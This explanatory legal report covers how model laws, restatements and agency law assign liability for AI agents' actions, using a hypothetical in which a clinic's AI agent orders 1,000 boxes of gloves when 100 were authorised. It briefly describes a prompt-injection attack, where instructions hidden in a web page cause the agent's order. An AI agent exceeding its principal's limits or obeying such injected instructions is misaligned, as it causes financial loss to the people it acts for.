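# Model laws, restatements and liability for what AI agents do

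## Who drafts model laws and restatements, and what a settled rule is

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal and takes actions, such as placing an order, without a person approving each one. People and firms now use AI agents to buy, sell and negotiate. When an order goes wrong, the dispute falls mostly under private law, the rules on contracts, agency and civil wrongs that determine what people and firms owe one another. Legislatures and courts make that law, but they often take its wording from expert bodies that cannot legislate themselves.

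Four such bodies matter most for AI agents. The American Law Institute, founded in 1923, is a private association of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. The Uniform Law Commission consists of lawyers appointed by the American states. The members of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) are States. The European Law Institute, founded in 2011, brings together jurists from across Europe. These bodies publish restatements, principles, uniform acts, model laws and model contract terms. None of these texts is binding when published. A text gains force if a court follows it, a legislature enacts it, or parties write it into their contract.

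AI agents already shop for ordinary consumers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an overview of the market at the start of 2026, OpenAI has put a checkout inside its chatbot, and Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature lets customers buy from other merchants without leaving Amazon by passing those merchants the customer's payment and address details. Many providers still make the user confirm a purchase, or cap its size. Firms also use automated systems to manage supply chains, place advertisements, and trade energy and currencies. In the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, UNCITRAL (2025) described most of this as routine and low-risk, but expected AI to handle more complex bargaining in time.

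### The glove order

A clinic tells its AI agent to buy up to 100 boxes of gloves at no more than $10 each. The AI agent orders 1,000 boxes at $9 each, for $9,000. The clinic has no use for 900 of the boxes, so it resells them at $6 each and loses $2,700.

The AI agent kept to the price limit but ordered ten times the permitted quantity. The clinic is the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the AI agent acts. The seller is the counterparty. The supplier, which provided the AI agent, and the developer, which built the underlying model, may be the same company.

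The order raises four questions:

1. Whose act was it? Lawyers call this attribution, the legal step that treats an AI agent's action as the action of a particular person.
2. Within what authority did the AI agent place it? Authority is the power to bind a principal. The principal may have given that power (actual authority), or the counterparty may reasonably have inferred it from the principal's conduct (apparent authority).
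3. Can the clinic undo the order?
4. Who bears the $2,700?

These questions are separate, though people often confuse them. An order can be the clinic's own act even if the clinic may cancel it. The clinic might have to pay the seller in full and then recover the money from the supplier. A text may settle one of these questions without settling the others.

### Five kinds of text

A restatement is an American Law Institute text that sets out existing judge-made law as rules, with comments, for courts to follow if they choose. The American Law Institute (2025) defines the content of a restatement as the law as it stands, or as a court might properly put it, so a restatement can do more than copy existing rules. The Institute also writes Principles, which recommend what the law should be where there is little settled law to restate. It writes these mainly for legislatures, public agencies and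 private organisations, and for courts only when a field is very new.

Restatements, draft statutes and principles use different verbs. Richard Revesz, then the Institute's Director, illustrated this with company boards in *Toward Clearer Guidance on Drafting Principles of the Law* (2019). In a restatement, directors *are* independent, as a judge would announce the law. In a statute for a legislature to enact, they *must* be independent, and in principles they *should* be. A judge can copy a sentence from a restatement straight into a decision, and a legislature can do the same with a draft statute, but somebody still has to turn principles into law.

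A uniform act is a statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafts for every American state to enact in the same words. The best known is the Uniform Commercial Code, which the Commission drafted with the American Law Institute and which every state has enacted at least in part. Under its *New Project Criteria*, the Commission calls an act "uniform" only if it expects a large number of states to enact it and making state laws the same is a principal objective. Otherwise the Commission issues a "model act", which can achieve most of its purpose even if some states enact only parts of it.

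A model law, which is easy to confuse with an American model act, is a statute that an international body drafts for States to enact, with changes if they wish. UNCITRAL (2007) explains in its guide to its work that a model law leaves States a good deal of room to depart from the text, which makes it easier to negotiate and accept than a convention, a treaty that leaves them little. UNCITRAL still urges States to change as little as possible, because each change reduces the uniformity that the model law is meant to achieve. A model law has no signatories, as UNCITRAL notes on its website, because it becomes an ordinary national statute once a parliament passes it.

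Model contract terms are ready-made clauses that bind only those who put them in their contract. UNCITRAL has long produced rules for this kind of use, such as its 1976 Arbitration Rules, which parties adopt by naming them in a clause. Model terms for AI agents are still being drafted. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) had reached its seventh version by 28 May 2026, but was still a working draft that the European Law Institute had not approved. The European Commission is also preparing model contract terms and has scheduled a public webinar on them for 9 December 2026.

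| Text | Drafter | Audience | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | American Law Institute | Courts | A court adopts the rule in a decision |
| Principles | American Law Institute, European Law Institute | Legislatures, agencies, private organisations, sometimes courts | A lawmaker, court or organisation chooses to act on them |
| Uniform act | Uniform Law Commission | American state legislatures | Enactment, state by state |
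| Model law | UNCITRAL, European Law Institute | National legislatures | Enactment, with or without changes |
| Model contract terms | European Law Institute, UNCITRAL, European Commission | Contracting parties | The parties' agreement |

### How a proposal becomes a text

At the American Law Institute, one or more Reporters, usually law professors, draft the text and work out the scope of a project with the Director. The Council, which is the Institute's governing board, or its Executive Committee must approve both the project and the Reporters. The Institute's *Project Life Cycle* describes the next steps. A Reporter writes a Preliminary Draft and takes comments from interested members of the Institute and from Advisers, who are practitioners, judges and scholars who know the subject. A revised draft goes to the Council. What the Council accepts goes to the whole membership as a Tentative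 Draft, which members debate and vote on at the Annual Meeting. Parts that fail go back to the Reporter. A text becomes the Institute's position only when both the Council and the members have approved it. Lawyers may cite it in court from then on, often years before the finished book appears. Early drafts can change drastically, so a quotation from one is weak evidence of the Institute's position.

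The Uniform Law Commission works more like a legislature. Anyone may propose a subject, and a study committee then examines whether states need an act and would pass one. The Commission aims to set up 12 to 15 study committees a year and send the best five or six subjects to drafting. A drafting committee hires an expert as its reporter and lets advisers and outside observers take part. The Commission spends at least two years on every act, and its commissioners go through the text section by section at two or more annual meetings. Each state then casts one vote. An act needs approval from a majority of the states present, and from at least twenty states in all, before it goes to state legislatures.

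The bodies that draft model laws and restatements are not yet working on AI agents. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced drafting committees on deed fraud and on who keeps the pets in a divorce, along with five new studies, including a joint study with the American Law Institute of who should bear the loss from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. As of March 2026, the Commission's *Study Committees* listed a study of neural data and mental privacy but nothing on software that buys and sells.

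UNCITRAL has three levels. The Commission meets once a year, working groups of State delegates do most of the drafting, and a small secretariat of lawyers prepares the papers. By tradition, delegates decide by consensus, not by vote. They try to meet every concern, but no single State can veto the prevailing view. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, the UNCITRAL text closest to the glove order, is a good example of this process, and UNCITRAL has a detailed record of its history. In 2018 Czechia proposed that the secretariat monitor smart contracts and AI, and the Commission asked for exploratory work. An expert meeting followed in 2021. In 2022 the Commission told its working group on electronic commerce to first collect and revise the provisions of older UNCITRAL texts that already applied to automated contracting, and only then look for new ones.

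The project took six years, most of it spent deciding what to cover. The working group wrote a set of principles and revised them over three week-long sessions between October 2022 and October 2023. The draft for the middle session included principles on state of mind and on liability, but neither became an article under that name. The secretariat recast the rest as model provisions, the Commission adopted ten articles on 11 July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended them to all States that December.

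The law of agency was among the nine subjects UNCITRAL first chose, in 1968, but by 2007 the Commission had still not taken it up. The UNCITRAL drafters of 2024 could therefore build on UNCITRAL's own provisions on electronic messages, but had none on when one person may bind another.

The European Law Institute can move faster. Under the *ELI Project Guidelines* (2024), a project starts with a proposal and a feasibility study that already contains sample provisions, and the Institute's Council decides whether to adopt it. Reporters draft, an advisory committee and interested members comment, and a meeting goes through the near-final text provision by provision. In the regular procedure, the Council approves the result and then the Fellows, the Institute's wider membership, accept or reject it without amendment. An accelerated procedure aims at Council approval within a year and needs no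 vote of the Fellows. The Institute chose the accelerated procedure for its model contract terms on AI agents, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, which gives a project period of December 2025 to March 2027. Fewer people will therefore have tested and endorsed the wording than under the regular procedure.

### Codifying a rule and proposing one

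Drafters codify a rule when they write down one that courts already follow, and propose a rule when they write one that courts do not follow yet, in the hope that courts or a legislature will adopt it. A court can check a codified rule against decided cases, but it has to judge a proposed rule on its merits.

In its handbook for the Reporters who draft restatements, the American Law Institute (2015) notes that "restate" can mean to state again or to state in a new form, and it treats the pull between the two as the central tension of the work. Reporters are to weigh four things: the rule that most courts follow, the trend, the fit with the rest of the law, and which rule would work better. If 30 states have adopted one rule but the 20 that considered the issue most recently adopted another, the Reporter has to take the trend seriously. A Reporter may therefore recommend a minority rule, provided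 that the text openly rejects the majority rule and gives reasons.

The handbook's example is a rule about gifts of property that take effect far in the future. Under the old rule, a gift failed if there was any possibility, however remote, that it would take effect too late. The Institute's second restatement of property law replaced this with a "wait-and-see" rule, under which courts look at what actually happens. Almost no court decisions supported the change, but many legislatures had made it, and the Institute treated their statutes much as it would a new line of cases.

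Courts have decided hardly any cases about AI agents. In October 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI, as a set of principles rather than a restatement. The Reporter, Mark Geistfeld of New York University, explained in the Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts had not yet decided enough cases to restate. The project covers bodily injury and property damage and leaves other harms to other projects.

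UNCITRAL thinks it can be wise to draft before the cases arrive, a practice it calls "preventive" harmonisation. If States receive a common text before each writes its own, their laws are less likely to diverge. Electronic commerce is its standard example. The American Law Institute is warier, at least about restatements. It accepts in its handbook that, because nobody elected it, it has no particular mandate to change public policy in major ways, and that its ability to do so well is limited. Each position seems right for some rules. Which party's computer sent a message is a technical matter on which almost any single clear answer is better than several. Who should pay for an AI agent's error is a choice between the interests of buyers, sellers and software companies, and expertise in drafting gives nobody special authority to make it.

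In the middle case, which is the most common with AI agents, a drafter takes a rule that courts have applied to human employees for a century and applies it to software. That application is a proposal, but citing the old cases can make it look better established than it is.

### Default and mandatory rules

A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule applies whatever they agree. Most commercial law consists of default rules, on the theory that businesses know their own affairs, and UNCITRAL counts party autonomy, the freedom to arrange things by contract, among the principles of its Model Law. The article on unexpected actions covers those that the person to whom the law attributes them could not reasonably have expected, and it opens with "Unless otherwise agreed by the parties". This agreement may be in a framework contract between two firms or in the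 rules of a platform that both use.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the Uniform Law Commission's statute on contracts made by computer, contains a mandatory rule that lets an individual escape a transaction with an automated system if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company cannot avoid this rule with a clause that makes the customer solely liable for the system's errors.

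Suppose the glove seller's standard terms put the risk of every automated mistake on the buyer. Those terms may remove the clinic's protection if it comes only from a default rule, but they would not override a mandatory rule that covers the clinic. The distinction therefore matters most where one side writes the contract and the other clicks to accept, as happens in much of what AI agents do. A default rule in a model law can look generous yet benefit almost nobody, because the parties with better lawyers have contracted out of it.

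### Four tests of a settled rule

In this report, a rule is settled if it passes all four of the tests below. Lawyers generally use the word more loosely.

Many texts address a legal question without fully answering it. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, for example, has an article on attribution that covers whose act an order was but leaves the legal consequences to whatever other law applies. UNCITRAL itself described the text as less than a complete code.

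A rule may not reach everyone it affects. Model contract terms bind only the firms that sign them, while a statute applies to everyone within its scope, which may be narrow. The Model Law covers the use of automated systems to form or perform a contract, such as one between a buyer and a seller. UNCITRAL distinguishes that from the contract under which a supplier provides the system. In the glove order, the Model Law therefore doesn't cover the clinic's dealings with the supplier of its system.

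A rule has been taken up if a legislature has enacted it or a court has decided a case by it. UNCITRAL keeps a table of enactments, which it updates when its secretariat learns of a new one, and collects court decisions on its texts. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the opinions that cite each section of a restatement. An entry in these records doesn't always show that the particular rule was taken up, because a State can enact a model law without its central article, and a judge can cite a restatement in order to reject it.

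One test of a settled rule is whether it has lasted. A rule may fail this test because a legislature repeals it, because courts drift away from it, or because technology changes until the words no longer fit. Drafters try to avoid the last problem by using neutral terms, which is why the Model Law refers to "automated systems" and never to smart contracts, a term that UNCITRAL thought too closely tied to one technology. Age alone proves little, since a rule can be in force for decades without anyone relying on it in court, but it is too early to tell whether a recent rule will last. UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law in 2024, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, so only the older text is old enough for us to judge whether its wording can outlast the technology its drafters had in mind.

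## Attribution: whose act it is when an AI agent acts

Software cannot own gloves or owe money, so a court that looks at the clinic's order for 1,000 boxes must first attribute the order to a person. That person could be the clinic, the supplier, the developer or, if the order went through an online marketplace, the marketplace's operator. Drafters have written rules for this step since the 1990s, and all of those rules attribute the act to a person. Drafters have found it harder to specify which person, especially now that few users build or run the software that acts for them.

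### Attribution, authentication and liability

Authentication checks that a message really came from the person whose name is on it. If a thief steals the clinic's password and orders gloves in its name, the seller has to find out whether the clinic sent the order. When the clinic's own AI agent places the order, the order's origin is clear, but it is uncertain whether a choice that no human at the clinic made can count as the clinic's. UNCITRAL's guide to its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting describes attribution as linking a system's output to a person "to the exclusion of the system itself", and treats authentication as a separate matter.

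Liability determines who pays, and a party can be liable for an act that is not attributed to it. A clinic that left its password on a noticeboard may have to pay for an order placed by a thief who used it, even though the order was not the clinic's act. Article 7(4) of the Model Law separates attribution from liability, though UNCITRAL accepts that a court will ordinarily have to decide attribution first.

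### Earlier rules: from programming a system to operating one

Article 13 of the 1996 UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce covers both attribution and authentication. It is based on an older UNCITRAL rule on the senders of bank payment orders. A message is attributed to the "originator" if the originator or a person with authority to act for the originator sent it, or if it came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically".

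The rest of the article is mostly about impostors and garbled messages. If the seller properly applied a checking procedure the clinic had agreed to, it may treat the order as the clinic's even if a thief sent it. That protection ends once the clinic has told the seller that the order is not genuine and the seller has had reasonable time to react. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (1999) accepted that a seller who had applied the agreed procedure might be able to rely on an order while knowing it was not the clinic's. The drafters thought this was justified to keep agreed procedures reliable.

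UNCITRAL wrote in the same guide that the purpose of article 13 was "not to assign responsibility". This is hard to reconcile with a rule that can make a clinic responsible for a thief's order. In a note on merging its electronic-commerce texts into one, UNCITRAL (2026) acknowledged that the article also allocates risk between the parties. It suggested this might explain why States have not widely enacted paragraphs 3 to 6, which cover impostors, errors and duplicates.

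The test for software is dated for a different reason. The drafters in 1996 had in mind electronic data interchange, in which the computers of two trading partners exchange orders in an agreed format. Each firm programmed its own computer or paid someone to do it. A clinic that subscribes to an AI agent does not program it in that sense. The developer trained the model for all its customers, the supplier built a product on it, and the clinic typed an instruction. A judge could read "on behalf of" to cover the clinic, but that would be a stretch because the supplier wrote its product for the market at large.

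Article 12 of the 2005 United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed each of the automated system's actions or the resulting contract. The article has no attribution rule, but the explanatory note from UNCITRAL, which prepared the treaty, attributes a message to the person on whose behalf the system is operated, rather than the person for whom it was programmed. That fits the clinic better, since a supplier can operate software on a customer's behalf without having written it for that customer.

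In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 covers "electronic agents", which it defines as programs that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to one without review by an individual. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this definition includes much more than AI. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms resulted, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

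Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, which a party may prove in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure worked. The official comment explains that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which the drafters regarded as a tool. They acknowledged that the rule might seem obvious, but wanted to make sure nobody would attribute a record to a machine instead of the person operating or programming it. They also foresaw that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

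Section 9 works well for a clinic with its own software. It gives a court little help in choosing between two people who could each have used the tool, because the court can apply the phrase "the act of the person" only if it already knows whose act it was. The drafters wrote in the comment that section 9 leaves the existing rules on attribution unchanged.

The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) of 2000 bars courts from denying a contract legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable, so courts look to state law. In 49 states that means the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which in turn relies on older judge-made rules. New York has not adopted the uniform act, so its courts go more directly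 to the state's general law.

### How UNCITRAL chose "the person who uses the system"

By 2019 the exploratory work that led to the Model Law on Automated Contracting had identified the validity of AI systems' actions, and liability for them, as possible subjects. In 2020 the secretariat proposed a narrower subject, the use of AI in negotiating, forming and performing contracts. State delegates first tried to write an attribution rule in Vienna in the autumn of 2022. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) shows that they soon found problems with the obvious candidate rules.

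The first draft attributed a system's output to its "operator", the person who "controls the automated system and benefits from its operation". Delegates could not tell whether a person had to meet both conditions or only one. If control were enough, a hacker who seized the system would become a party to the contract. A hacker might well benefit too, so one suggestion was to replace the benefit condition with deploying the system for trade.

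The secretariat returned the same week with a version much closer to the 2005 note. It attributed a message to the person on whose behalf the system ran, and presumed that this was the person who controlled the system and, in words still in brackets, used it in commercial activities. This time the difficulty was online platforms. A platform operator supplies and controls a system through which many users make contracts with one another, but it is not a party to those contracts, so a control test would identify the wrong person. Delegates broadly supported dropping the word "operator".

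A 2022 proposal would have let operators deny attribution of an erroneous output if they had taken all reasonable measures to prevent the error. Others objected that errors belonged to the law of mistake, and that an exception only for automated contracts would discriminate against automation. They also thought a clear rule would give operators a reason to prevent errors. Their view largely prevailed, and the final text contains the opposite rule.

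In July 2024 the Commission settled on attributing an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the session report, UNCITRAL (2024), one suggestion was to attribute it to the person "having the strongest link with a specific action". Other delegates were wary of putting a novel legal concept into a statute, so that test went into the guide instead. The Commission also rejected "on whose behalf the system is used", because it might create uncertainty about the law of agency.

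Delegates disagreed about what "that purpose" meant. If it meant forming or performing a contract, a court might have to examine the user's state of mind, which they wanted to avoid. If it meant carrying out the action in question, the rule was circular, because it attributed the action to whoever used the system to carry it out. The guide adopts the second reading and avoids the circularity only by adding a list of factors for identifying the person with the strongest link.

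### The Model Law step by step

Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". UNCITRAL inserted "necessary" so that a system would not fall outside the law merely because a human oversees it. The clinic's AI agent therefore qualifies even if a manager checks some of its orders. A second paragraph clarifies that the system may be non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, which brings in AI systems without naming them. The drafters avoided "autonomous" because they thought it might suggest that a machine has a will of its own, and in article 5 they wrote "action" instead of "decision" for the same reason.

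Under article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity or enforceability on the sole ground that no human reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The same rule protects individual actions, such as an offer or an insurer's automated rejection of a claim. An optional paragraph extends the rule to contracts that a system performs but did not necessarily form. Delegates left that paragraph to each State because in some legal systems it might imply that such contracts would otherwise be invalid. Every other objection remains available. If the clinic and the seller had agreed that a human must approve each order, article 5 would not protect an order that nobody approved.

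Article 7 sets out the attribution rule in stages. Paragraph 1 applies any procedure the parties have agreed on. The clinic and the seller might agree that any order carrying the clinic's account code counts as the clinic's, or they might both have accepted a platform's rules on the point. If there is no such procedure, paragraph 2 attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if that person doesn't know what the system did. UNCITRAL wants courts to apply the test objectively, based on the circumstances rather than anyone's actual state of mind.

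Under paragraph 3, nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The Commission first considered this rule as a replacement for article 8, the optional article on unexpected actions, and then kept both. An order can therefore be the clinic's act under article 7 even if article 8 stops the seller from relying on it.

Attributing an action to the clinic does not settle what the clinic knew, and many rules of contract law depend on what a party knew. Suppose the seller's system tells the clinic's AI agent that it does not accept returns, and no employee ever sees the message. While the draft still contained a provision on state of mind, one suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be inferred from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the person used it. The Commission left judges to identify the relevant factors case by case.

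Under Article 10, a party that fails to comply with a rule of law is not relieved of the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless other law provides otherwise. UNCITRAL intends this to cover breach of contract too. If the clinic's system fails to send a payment on time, the clinic has paid late. An earlier draft required the operator to ensure that the system complied with applicable laws. Delegates could read that in several ways, and the operator might be a third party, so the Commission chose a rule aimed at the contracting parties.

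### When the clinic runs its own AI agent

Suppose the clinic subscribes to an AI agent, connects it to its purchasing account and sets the limits on quantity and price. The AI agent is an automated system under article 1, and article 5 prevents either side from challenging the sale merely because no human looked at it. Since the clinic has no earlier agreement with the seller, there is no agreed procedure and article 7(2) applies.

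UNCITRAL's guide offers five factors for finding the person with the strongest link to the action, and the list is open-ended. The table applies them to this case and to one in which a platform runs the AI agent.

| Factor | Clinic's own AI agent | Platform's AI agent for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Who deployed the system | The clinic | The platform, though each user chose to trade through it |
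| Who controlled the system's settings and the action | Mostly the clinic, which set the limits | Mostly the platform, within limits the users entered |
| Who gained from the action | The clinic, which got gloves | The clinic, the seller and the platform, which earned commission |
| Nature and purpose of the contract | A clinic buying gloves | A clinic buying gloves from a seller |
| Trade usage and past practice | The clinic's earlier purchases, if any | The way trades on the platform usually work |

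In the first case, the order is the clinic's act, and under article 7(3) the extra 900 boxes do not change that. Almost every factor points to the clinic. The best argument against this is that the supplier and the developer controlled how the software treats a quantity limit, and the limit failed. But neither of them wanted gloves or dealt with the seller.

Attribution is harder when a third party interferes with the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads and then follows. Suppose such a page caused the order for 1,000 boxes. The message came from the clinic's system through the proper account, so it would pass any check on its origin. One suggestion in the 2022 debate was that third-party interference could prevent attribution, while other contract rules would deal with malfunctions. The 2024 guide lists third-party interference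 among the situations that article 8 covers, and article 8 applies only once the law has attributed an action to a party. On that reading, the order is still the clinic's. If the clinic's State had left out article 8, which is optional, the clinic would have to rely on the State's existing law of mistake.

### When a platform runs one AI agent for both sides

Now suppose the clinic and the seller both use an online marketplace that has its own AI agent. The clinic enters its need for gloves, and the seller enters its stock and lowest price. The marketplace's agent sets the quantity and a price of $9, then concludes the sale. It makes the same mistake and sells the clinic 1,000 boxes.

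This arrangement involves several contracts. UNCITRAL's *Exploratory work on digital platforms and private law* (2026) describes a "triangulation" in which each user has a "vertical" contract with the platform and the users have a "horizontal" contract with each other. The seller's claim to $9,000 arises under the horizontal contract, which is the one the Model Law applies to.

The factors now point to different parties. Deployment and control point mostly to the platform, whose software chose the quantity, but the nature of the contract points to the clinic, because the clinic was buying the gloves. Benefit points to every party. If the platform charges the seller 2 per cent, it earns $180 on the mistaken sale instead of the $18 it would have earned on the correct one. UNCITRAL does not weight or rank the factors.

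UNCITRAL tries to keep courts from attributing the transaction to the platform. Its guide explains that article 7(2) is not concerned with who operates the system, and that the operator may be a third party offering it as a service. A court following the guide would attribute the purchase to the clinic and the sale to the seller, although a single system produced both. That seems sensible when the platform is purely an intermediary. The court would reach this result mainly from the nature of the contract, and would have to discount the two factors that look most like "using" a system in the ordinary sense.

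The result looks worse if the platform is also the seller. UNCITRAL's work on platforms distinguishes a marketplace, where the operator only connects buyers with sellers, from a model in which the operator buys goods and resells them. In the resale model, the company that controls the AI agent also profits from a bigger order, and attributing the purchase to the clinic would let the seller write its customer's order. The clinic might have a good defence on other grounds, but under article 7(2) it could fairly argue that the strongest link is to the platform, and the guide contains no answer.

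In practice, article 7(1) will decide many of these cases before a court reaches the factors, because the platform's rules can state that every trade made through a user's account is that user's act. The difficulty is that platform operators write those rules. According to UNCITRAL's work on platforms, operators habitually use contracts of adhesion, which users can accept or refuse but not negotiate, and which businesses and consumers seldom read or understand. The Model Law contains no test of whether an attribution procedure is fair.

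### How much of this is settled

Many lawyers would regard attribution as the easy part of the glove order. The texts from 1996 to 2024 all attribute the act to a human being or a company, and it cannot be attributed to the machine, which has no assets and no legal personality. Courts have reached the same view under general law. In a 2020 dispute over trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange, judges of Singapore's Court of Appeal disagreed about the doctrine of mistake, but UNCITRAL's working group noted that none of them doubted the contract was valid.

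The case people usually cite is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which the tribunal decided without special legislation on automation. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. In fact, the airline did not allow claims after travel, as another page of its website explained. Air Canada refused the refund and argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website,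 whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision supports the easy view, with some limits. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a contract. The chatbot gave information and made no purchases. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked, but the tribunal did not need any, because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website and nobody else could plausibly have been responsible for what it said.

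That last point matters for services that third parties operate. The tribunal looked, in effect, at whose website the customer was dealing with. The same reasoning would attribute the glove marketplace's acts to the platform, whereas UNCITRAL's guide points to the platform's users. Each approach is reasonable for the kind of case it was meant for. They agree when a firm runs an AI agent under its own name and for its own business, but can disagree when one company runs the agent and another person wants the goods. The checkout tools that AI companies now offer to shoppers fall into the second group. With these tools, though, the shopper usually gives the instruction and often confirms the purchase, so it is much easier to attribute the act to the shopper than to the clinic in the marketplace example.

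If the purchase is attributed to the clinic, the clinic has to try to recover its loss from the platform. A defender of the easy view can reply that this is a question of liability, not attribution, and the reply works if recovery is realistic. But platform contracts commonly limit the operator's liability and require arbitration, as UNCITRAL's work on platforms records, so the clinic may end up bearing the loss.

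Where a principal runs its own AI agent, the American rule passes all four tests of a settled rule. It establishes whose act the order was, it covers both buyer and seller, 49 states have enacted it, and it dates from 1999. Where a platform runs an AI agent for both sides and its rules don't address attribution, neither the uniform act nor the Model Law gives a clear answer, so the rule fails the first test. The Model Law's factors improve on "the act of the person" because they identify what a judge should consider, but they don't settle how to decide when the factors conflict.

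UNCITRAL may soon widen its 2024 rule on attribution. In a 2026 note, its secretariat raised the possibility of replacing the 1996 test of who programmed the system with the 2024 rule, and of applying that rule to automated messages outside contracts as well. State delegations supported further work on the merged text, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* by ICLRC, a research centre that observes the Commission's sessions. The secretariat's separate outline for a text on platforms omits attribution but covers how a platform's rules become part of a user's contract and how the operator may change them. Article 7(1) leaves attribution to those platform rules.

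## Authority: when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions

The clinic can object that it asked for only 100 boxes of gloves. Attribution doesn't settle that objection, because the order can be the clinic's act even though nobody there allowed it. If a human employee had bought the gloves, a court would ask whether the employee had authority to buy so many. Agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, has long had answers to that question, but it assumes three people, the principal, the legal agent and the counterparty, any of whom can owe money to the others. An AI agent cannot owe money, and lawyers disagree about how much of agency law still works when software takes the legal agent's place.

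### When a human buyer exceeds a limit

Suppose the clinic gives its instruction to a purchasing clerk, who orders 1,000 boxes. In the United States, the standard text on agency is the American Law Institute's third restatement. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act for them and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

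A legal agent has actual authority for an act if the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. The clinic's private intentions therefore don't count. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning and says nothing about cost. The assistant probably has authority to pay $150 for an overnight courier, even though others charge $100 and $75. The clerk could likewise have had authority for the glove order. If the clinic had ten branches, and a reasonable clerk would have read the limit as 100 boxes for each, the clerk had actual authority to order 1,000. The clinic would bear the whole $2,700 and could not claim it from the clerk.

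If the clerk knew that the limit covered the whole purchase, the clerk had no actual authority to order 1,000 boxes. The seller can still hold the clinic to the order if the clerk had apparent authority, which English and Australian lawyers often call ostensible authority. The seller must reasonably have believed that the clerk had authority, and that belief must be traceable to something the clinic said or did, not just to the clerk's own assurances.

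Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the restatement as its Reporter, illustrates the rule with two cases. *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company hired singers for recitals that showed how faithful its records were. The company had told its representative to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised the singers payment regardless. The court held the company to his promises because the music trade normally hired singers on those terms and nothing warned them of the limit. In a 2006 case, a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express ordered scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. He had no position at the company, which had only let him use its office and email. The court refused to make Recovery Express pay. It reasoned that if a company email address were enough, a night watchman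 could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

The Edison case helps the glove seller if the clinic put the clerk in charge of purchasing. The clinic would then owe $9,000 and lose $2,700 on the resale. It could claim that loss from the clerk, because a legal agent has a duty to act only within actual authority. Even if the clinic did nothing to suggest that the clerk had authority, it could be liable under a rule called estoppel. A person who notices that a seller is relying on a false belief about authority, and takes no reasonable steps to correct it, is liable to the seller if the seller justifiably relied on that belief and was harmed by doing so. This rule could apply to a clinic that saw a confirmation for 1,000 boxes and kept quiet while the seller shipped them.

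A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards, and the law then treats the act as authorised from the start. Conduct can count as approval, provided that the principal knows the important facts. The clinic resold the 900 surplus boxes. If it was free to reject them but sold them as its own, a court could well find that it had ratified the purchase. A principal has to ratify a whole transaction or none of it, so the clinic could not approve the $9 price and refuse the quantity. Ratification usually protects the clerk from the clinic's claims, but not if the clinic ratified to avoid a loss.

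Finally, a person who makes a contract for someone else impliedly promises the counterparty that they have authority to do so. This promise is called the implied warranty of authority. If the clerk had neither actual nor apparent authority, and the clinic did not ratify, the order does not bind the clinic, and the seller can recover from the clerk what it would have gained from the contract. If the market price of the surplus boxes is $6, that gain is again $2,700. A seller who knew that the clerk lacked authority recovers nothing, because it did not rely on the promise.

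So a clerk who knowingly breaks a clear limit is liable to either the principal or the seller, unless the seller knew of the limit. But few clerks can pay for a large mistake, so in practice apparent authority often determines whether the principal or the seller bears the loss.

### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

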